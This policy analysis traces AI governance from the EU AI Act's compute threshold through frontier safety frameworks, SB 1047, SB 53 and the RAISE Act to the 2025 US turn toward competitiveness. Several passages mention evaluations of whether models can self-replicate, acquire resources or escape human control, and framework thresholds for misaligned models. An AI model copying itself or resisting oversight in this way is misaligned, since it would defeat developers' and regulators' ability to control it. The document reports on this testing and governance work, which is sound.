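Systemic risks are those that come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products built on them. Providers of such models must also evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. An explanatory passage in the 6 December draft listed among these risks help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. These risks are not tied to a particular product, and several also appear in the frontier safety frameworks that companies were beginning to publish.

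### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has these high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words a model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

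Two models on either side of the threshold might be almost equally capable, so the Act allows exceptions in both directions. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, and doing so would be a first-order change.

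Gstrein and colleagues find the general criteria vague and the computing-power threshold "overly precise". They suspect that legislators at some point stopped considering technical details and gave the authorities what they needed to start investigating the largest models. The computing power used in training is easy to check before anyone has used a model, but it doesn't measure the harm the model might do.

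### The Code of Practice and the 2026 powers

The Act's duties are quite general and don't specify, for example, how thorough a model evaluation must be. The details went into a Code of Practice, which was drafted with nearly a thousand stakeholders and published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act until formal technical standards exist, while other companies must show it in another way.

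By July 2026 the code had more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Uuk. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Uuk sees the code as a way to update expectations without amending the law, but accepts that critics can reasonably ask whether a voluntary document should have so much influence.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, have a model removed from the EU market, and impose fines. The ceiling on these fines is the same as for most other breaches of the Act. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

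The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff in July 2026, and 60 independent experts advise it and can alert it to systemic risks. National authorities still supervise most AI products. The Office's authority over general-purpose models is new, since the member states' regulators never had it.

### Adaptation or a second logic

Uuk argues that the EU institutions adapted the Act successfully. They saw a technological shift during the negotiations, wrote rules for it and set up a body that can refine them. He also says that the Act has not solved the problem of governing general-purpose AI and that its effectiveness depends on enforcement.

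Critics doubt that general-purpose models fit the Act's risk categories. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, written before the final deal, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared the attempt to fit them in to putting a square peg into a round hole. Rangone and Megale, in *Risks Without Rights?*, warn that sorting risks in advance may make the law obsolete, and think the spread of language models has already shown this. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that no fixed categories can work, however detailed, because companies keep recombining systems and redesigning them to get around the rules. Paz's argument is theoretical, and it would apply equally to a threshold for models and a list of uses.

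The Act does now contain two ways of deciding how strict to be:

| | Rules for uses | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What officials classify | A system with an intended purpose | A model, whatever its purpose |
| What makes the rules stricter | The harm that the use could cause | High capabilities, presumed from training computation |
| Who supervises | Mostly national authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |
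| How companies show compliance | Conformity assessment, mostly their own | The Code of Practice or another adequate method |

Each reading seems right about a different set of duties. The documentation that every developer must provide helps the use-based rules work, because the maker of the hiring tool can now find out what the model can and can't do. The systemic-risk duties, by contrast, would apply even if every customer used the model for something harmless. They look like stretching in Hall's sense, since they cover the anomaly by adding a test that the rest of the Act doesn't use. By Hall's definitions, the whole episode looks like a second-order change, because the EU gained new instruments but there is little sign that it changed the ranking of its goals.

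Stretching the risk categories to cover general-purpose models matters only if it causes trouble in practice. Fining a developer for failing to publish a training summary would not by itself settle whether it does, because the fine would show only that the Commission was willing to enforce the rules, which neither side disputes in principle. A problem that crossed the boundary between model and product would be better evidence.

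Suppose applicants complained that the hiring tool ranked women too low, and the model was the cause. If the law has adapted well, the national authority could use the developer's documentation to trace the fault, and correcting the model would fix the tutor too. If the two logics conflict, the tool's maker might blame the model, and the model's developer might blame how the maker used it. The AI Office and the national authority might then reach different conclusions, or each wait for the other to act.

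This boundary has already caused some friction. In April 2026, during talks on amending the Act, the Council of the EU (2026) was still seeking flexibility from member states on who should supervise a system when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, as with an ordinary chatbot from a large AI developer. This mildly supports the critics, but EU institutions often argue over who supervises what, and the dispute doesn't show that supervision had failed.

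Another test would come if a model trained below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations turned out to have dangerous capabilities. Uuk's reading would look stronger if the Commission quickly designated the model and required safeguards, and the critics' reading would look stronger if it waited for lawmakers to amend the Act. The investigations of developers reported in late 2026 may also show whether the Commission is willing to restrict a valuable model. The hiring-tool case can't be tested fully for some time, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027.

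## How frontier safety frameworks became an official alternative

In late 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over how to regulate general-purpose AI models, AI companies had begun to publish their own approach, frontier safety frameworks. These were ready, or nearly ready, when politicians began to take dangerous AI models seriously, so officials who wanted to act could rely on them, much as Thatcher had relied on monetarism.

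### How a framework works

A developer first identifies a way its models might contribute to severe harm, such as by helping someone attack a power grid. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it considers that harm realistic enough to need stronger safeguards, and tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer is supposed to add the safeguards and hold the model back until they work.

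Most safeguards protect against either misuse or theft. Filters can block dangerous requests, but a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without the filters. Frameworks therefore usually include security standards for the weights as well.

OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table is based on OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and, for the last step, its *Path to Astra*.

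| Step | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Choose a danger | It was already tracking help with cyberattacks |
| Set a threshold | At the Critical level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
| Test | After internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level |
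| Add safeguards | It tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard |
| Decide | After more tests, it announced on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model and needed stronger safeguards |

OpenAI acted before it was sure Astra had crossed the threshold. This is sensible, because a developer that waits for proof may spend weeks using a dangerous model without enough protection. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and chose which work to pause. It treated the highest level as a reason to strengthen safeguards on release, not to withhold the model.

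### Research proposals and the letters of 2023

Researchers were testing models for dangerous capabilities before most politicians had heard of such tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it disclosed that an outside team, which later became METR, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major developer paused. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, but did not draft any themselves.

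In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide decisions about training and release. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement had even less policy content than the pause letter, but their signatures made it hard for officials to dismiss the concern as one held only by outsiders.

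Anthropic published its framework on 19 September, borrowing the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped that other companies would copy the policy, that governments might eventually turn such policies into law, and that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act.

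A conditional pause was much easier for companies to accept than the one in the open letter, because it required little of them until a model reached the threshold. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced or published similar frameworks.

This fits Kingdon's theory fairly well, since public attention arrived when researchers already had part of a solution. The tests existed before the letters, so the letters did not produce the frameworks on their own. But the alternative was still unfinished, since the first company policy came almost six months after the first letter.

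### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release. On 30 October, Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the computing thresholds were stopgaps until the Commerce Department could define better ones. Until President Trump revoked it, the order gave the government information about models but no new power to stop a release.

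On 27 October 2023, 38 days after Anthropic published its policy, the British government issued a guide for companies called *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The first of its nine recommended practices was "responsible capability scaling", which was essentially Anthropic's approach under a different name. At the Bletchley summit the following week, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

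At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Governments had no way to enforce these promises, but the commitment to stop, which had started as one company's policy, was now part of a government-sponsored international agreement.

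Some of the people involved also moved into government. In April 2024 the US government chose Paul Christiano, who had founded the organisation whose testing team became METR, to lead safety work at its new AI Safety Institute. In Hall's terms this is some evidence of a shift in authority, since someone who had helped develop the tests now advised a government on how to use them.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

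The letters of 2023 also started a fight over whose expertise should guide policy. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper behind her dispute with Google answered the pause letter within days. They argued that it distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they built their systems. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained to Sunak that it had shut out the people most affected by AI.

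Researchers who worried about catastrophe, including Bengio, replied that governments could deal with both problems, and that it was too dangerous to wait for a catastrophe to prove that one was possible. The two groups also disagreed about what counted as evidence, much as Hall's rival economists did. Researchers who study discrimination can point to people who lost a job or a loan, while those who study bioweapons risk have mostly test results and trends.

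Much of the argument was about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. They assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, such as bias, or described its benefits. They then measured how worried participants were about each kind of risk.

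Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to public opinion, at least in the short term.

The experiments are weaker evidence about politics. Legislatures have more trouble finding time for two bills than people have worrying about two risks at once, and the critics were also concerned about research money and access to ministers. The experiments did not measure competition for legislative time, funding or access. The policy record is mixed. The British summit concentrated on frontier risks, as the campaigners said, but Executive Order 14110 also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, and the EU added its rules for models without removing those for hiring or credit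 scoring.

Catastrophic-risk researchers gained new institutions, mainly the AI safety institutes, while existing regulators kept responsibility for discrimination and consumer harm. Authority over AI policy seems to have expanded to include these researchers more than it passed to them from other experts.

### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature tried to write much of the approach into law in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

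Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. The EU's original categories rested on similar reasoning, so in effect he favoured regulating uses by risk over regulating models. Industry pressure may have mattered more than these arguments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although Anthropic wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

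Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. He signed Senate Bill 53 a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
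|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety document | Required | Required and published | Required and published |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
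| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The two laws that passed kept the requirement to publish a framework but dropped the ban on release. Under SB 53, a large developer can change the framework it has to follow, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A company whose safeguards fell short could therefore, in principle, rewrite its framework instead of delaying the model.

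Both GovAI and Anthropic trace these laws, and parts of the EU's rules, to the companies' voluntary frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the laws do require almost exactly the kind of document that companies were already publishing. This existing practice probably made the laws easier to pass. It may also have limited how far the laws went, since legislators had a model for disclosure but none for deciding when a government should overrule a developer.

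### What changed in the companies' frameworks by 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the industry list on its own.

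Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also thinks some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

Under the policy, Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that meets the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is controlling the risk well, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. These situations don't include a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would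 "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report making that argument.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the original promise was unbreakable, but it also means outsiders had less protection than many of them believed.

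OpenAI made its largest changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked and cut its risk levels from four to two. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the two lower levels had helped people compare models, even if they triggered nothing. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it said little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

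In 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the laws in California and the EU. Its older framework continues to guide the company's own decisions and can define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. Keeping the documents separate lets both companies revise their voluntary promises without necessarily changing what they owe regulators. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

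Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its safety framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. It also expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control, and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind has warned that whether it adopts some safeguards may depend on what its competitors do.

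| | Kept | Weakened or removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds and a senior official responsible for the policy | The promise to hold back whatever competitors do | Risk reports every three to six months, public goals and outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds | Persuasion and the two lower risk levels | A document for legal duties and guidelines for safety during training |
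| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | No firm promise to act if competitors do not | Harmful manipulation and more reviews of internal use |

The companies' frameworks now cover more of what happens before release, and Anthropic publishes much more than it used to. But the companies' promises to stop have become more conditional, and without a credible commitment to stop, a framework is mainly a way of reporting risk.

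### Companies as their own judges

Developers choose which dangers their frameworks include, and their choices differ. Astra's hacking ability triggered OpenAI's strictest measures, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but still thought it odd to leave them out.

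Thresholds have also been harder to apply than Anthropic expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but by the time researchers finished one, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but admitted that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

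One way to meet the threshold for automated research, for example, is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, or a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress. Because the gains multiply, that would be 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain.

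Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the pace of AI progress had increased by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). With a ninefold baseline, that would be a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and it is doubtful that anyone can measure AI progress so precisely. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

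On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing did not announce a halt, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner points out that the public can't check the forecasts Anthropic relied on.

When companies wrote the first frameworks, almost nobody else had the access or skill to test their models. They have since given more outsiders access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents escaping human control at four companies, and two developers have since let evaluators work inside the company. SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest assessment could now lead to a fine.

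Outside reviewers have been willing to disagree with companies in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text. But METR could not make the company change its decisions, and Anthropic's policy leaves the final judgement on deployment to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

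In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) instead proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers that volunteered would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This would take the judgement away from the developer but keep it with specialists. Developers might look for the most lenient certifier, so the plan depends on the government being willing to withdraw a bad certifier's authority.

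### Computing thresholds

Another problem is that the laws use training computation to decide which developers to cover. This approach assumes that dangerous models need huge, expensive and therefore visible computing clusters, which Kembery (2024) calls the "Big Compute" assumption in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. The assumption suits regulators because it lets them watch only a few large companies.

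However, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in about 28 months, which is well below the American threshold.

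Fixed thresholds also become too broad over time. Ball notes that as computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for today's frontier will eventually cover ordinary models from small firms.

Developers have also changed how they use computation. For several years they improved models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. "Reasoning" models gain much of their ability from further training with rewards and from working longer on each question after training. Caputo argued in early 2025 that counting only pretraining computation would miss these gains. Several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs at the time, but his argument requires only that other methods also add capability, not that pretraining has stopped working.

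Legislators have partly addressed this. SB 53 counts computation from both the original training run and later training, and it requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. The law's revenue test is a step towards Ball's suggestion to regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, because a company remains large even when its methods change. But a small company with an efficient and dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties.

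This criticism applies less to the frameworks themselves, since they depend mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI judged Astra by its ability to attack computer systems, and would have assigned it the same level however it had acquired that ability. Regulators can best use computation to decide which developers to look at first. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 is strongest where they also use the threshold to decide which developers they can ignore.

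### Replacement or extension

Frontier frameworks share the central idea of risk-based regulation but apply it to a model's abilities instead of a product's purpose. No government that adopted them used them to replace its rules for hiring, credit or medical products. Caputo describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sectoral ones, which matches what happened in the EU and California.

The frameworks arguably contained a more radical idea. Developers originally promised to stop developing a valuable product because of a harm that had not yet occurred, and a government that enforced such a promise would be putting safety ahead of growth. The Seoul companies accepted this in principle. But California's governor vetoed the bill that came closest to making the promise law, later statutes left it out, and the leading developers made their own versions more conditional.

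By Hall's definitions, SB 53 and the RAISE Act look like second-order changes because they added a new instrument, the mandatory safety framework, and extended risk-based regulation to models without clearly changing how goals were ranked. A law that let officials keep a profitable model off the market over its developer's objections would be better evidence of a paradigm shift, but neither California nor New York passed one.

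## How policy turned from safety to competitiveness without a crisis

Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025. That day, he revoked the federal order that had required developers to report their largest training runs. No AI disaster or obvious policy failure happened between the election and the revocation. In Hall's model, anomalies discredit the officials in charge, and authority then moves to other people. In this case, authority moved first, through an election in which AI was a minor issue, so the episode is a good test of whether a shift needs an anomaly.

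Most of the steps that followed changed very little law.

| Date | Event | Effect on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order on AI | Removes the basis for the reporting duties |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a new order on AI | Agencies must review what they did under the old one |
| 11 February 2025 | The US and UK decline to sign the Paris summit statement | None |
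| February 2025 | The European Commission drops a proposed law on liability for AI | None, since it was only a proposal |
| 3 June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute gets a new name | No known change in its powers |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the White House publishes its AI Action Plan | None directly |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules | None until July 2026 |
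| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Overrides no state law, but threatens lawsuits and loss of funding |

### The January orders

On 20 January, Trump cancelled 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda at once, and the AI order was 59th on the list. The reasons he gave, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation. But the Republican Party had already promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the AI order, arguing that the order hindered innovation.

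Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and did not list safety among these goals. Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to find anything agencies had done under the 2023 order that might hinder that aim. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan. The OECD (2026), in its database of national AI policies, calls the order a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risk.

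*Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) reports that the White House budget office also rewrote its guidance on how federal agencies use AI. The office removed all references to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement that people should not face discrimination by algorithms, and told agencies first to remove barriers to innovation. This was one of the few changes with a direct practical effect, because the guidance governs the federal government's own AI systems.

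### Vance's speech and the Paris statement

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. "Hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, he said, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also argued that when a dominant company wants regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. By that reasoning, the AI executives' signatures on the 2023 statement about extinction were grounds for suspicion.

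He ended by saying that safety concerns had not all gone "out the window, but focus matters". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". A lobbyist's praise for a speech is weak evidence of a shift in policy.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement, while 58 countries, including China, signed it along with the EU and the African Union Commission. One of the statement's six priorities includes "safe" among seven adjectives (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul but did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm or promise anything new about dangerous models.

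Refusing to sign the Paris declaration was a poor measure of a government's attitude to safety. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that a British spokesman complained the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text too vague. Anthropic's chief executive called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trump administration and some of the people most worried about AI rejected the summit's approach for nearly opposite reasons.

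### Federal policy and the states

On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the center would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The word "demonstrable" may exclude dangers that no test can yet show, such as models escaping human control.

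Much of the institute's work continued, however. NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses the centre, described the centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published the reaction of an advocacy group that favours safeguards. The group welcomed the change as continuing the institute's core mission.

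The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July. It called for removing policies that unnecessarily hinder AI development or use, but also for the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. These were recommendations that agencies or Congress still had to act on.

House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump then tried to achieve something similar by executive order. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) explains that states had passed laws on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency. Trump objected that companies would face 50 different sets of rules and that some laws, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, might force models to give false answers.

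The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out how the administration would put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States with laws on that list would lose some federal broadband money. Agencies would also consider whether they could withhold other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law.
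- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state rules.
- Two White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

The last item is an acknowledgement that the president could not repeal state laws himself. They stayed in force until a court or Congress acted.

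### The EU's delays

European leaders also talked about growth in Paris. French president Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen both promised to cut red tape, although Macron added that people would reject AI if they couldn't trust it. Von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (Yadav, 2025) points out that the EU signalled deregulation at the same summit where its members endorsed the statement. Days later the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI systems.

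The larger step came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the digital omnibus. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for systems that form part of a product. The amendment postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. It became law only in July 2026, so the original deadlines still stood in March 2026.

The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were late. The amendment loosened the law but also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which suggests that policymakers still cared about preventing harm.

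### The study of "regulatory softening"

Mark and Morison, legal scholars at Queen's University Belfast, see these changes as part of a wider trend. In a November 2025 article in *Politics and Governance*, they argue that the United States, the EU and China have all moved towards "regulatory softening", by which they mean favouring innovation over precaution.

They reached this conclusion by reading policy papers, proposals and government statements, mostly from 2020 to early 2025. They chose documents that were prominent in public debate and had influenced regulation. Loosely following a method by the policy theorist Carol Bacchi, they asked what each government assumed the problem to be in its policies and what it left out. They were mainly interested in how public bodies use algorithms to make decisions, for example in courts. Few rules cover this directly, so they used general AI policy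 as a proxy.

| | The problem, in their reading | Evidence of softening | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An "innovation gap" | The 2023 order revoked and agency guidance rewritten | Earlier administrations also avoided binding rules |
| EU | A "trust deficit" | The liability directive withdrawn, with promises of less red tape | The AI Act stayed in force |
| China | A "stability risk" | Rules for generative AI in 2023 that were lighter than the draft | The softening began in 2022, and labelling rules followed in 2025 |

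The study is good evidence that officials in all three places had begun to talk more about innovation. It is weaker evidence that regulation decreased overall, because Mark and Morison did not count the rules each government added and removed. Their choice of prominent documents may also have favoured bold announcements over the routine work of implementing older laws. They call the trend "post-2024" but date China's softening from 2022, and this earlier start makes a single common cause less likely.

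### Explanations for the turn

Mark and Morison offer several likely causes, including economic competition, national security and renewed optimism about technology, but they do not test them against one another. The timing of events helps a little in distinguishing between these causes.

Trump justified the December order partly by describing a race with adversaries for AI supremacy. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, also gives rivalry between the United States and China a central role, arguing that it has brought talks on global governance to a standstill. But the rivalry was not new. Trump had signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, and a fairly constant pressure can't explain why policy changed in January 2025.

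The best candidate for a sudden shock is DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that released a free reasoning model that month. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%. But Trump had revoked the 2023 order a week before the fall, and his party had promised the repeal the previous summer. DeepSeek probably made the new policy easier to defend, but it can't have started it. Rivalry better explains which safety work survived, because cyberattacks, weapons and foreign influence all involve adversaries and biased hiring software does not.

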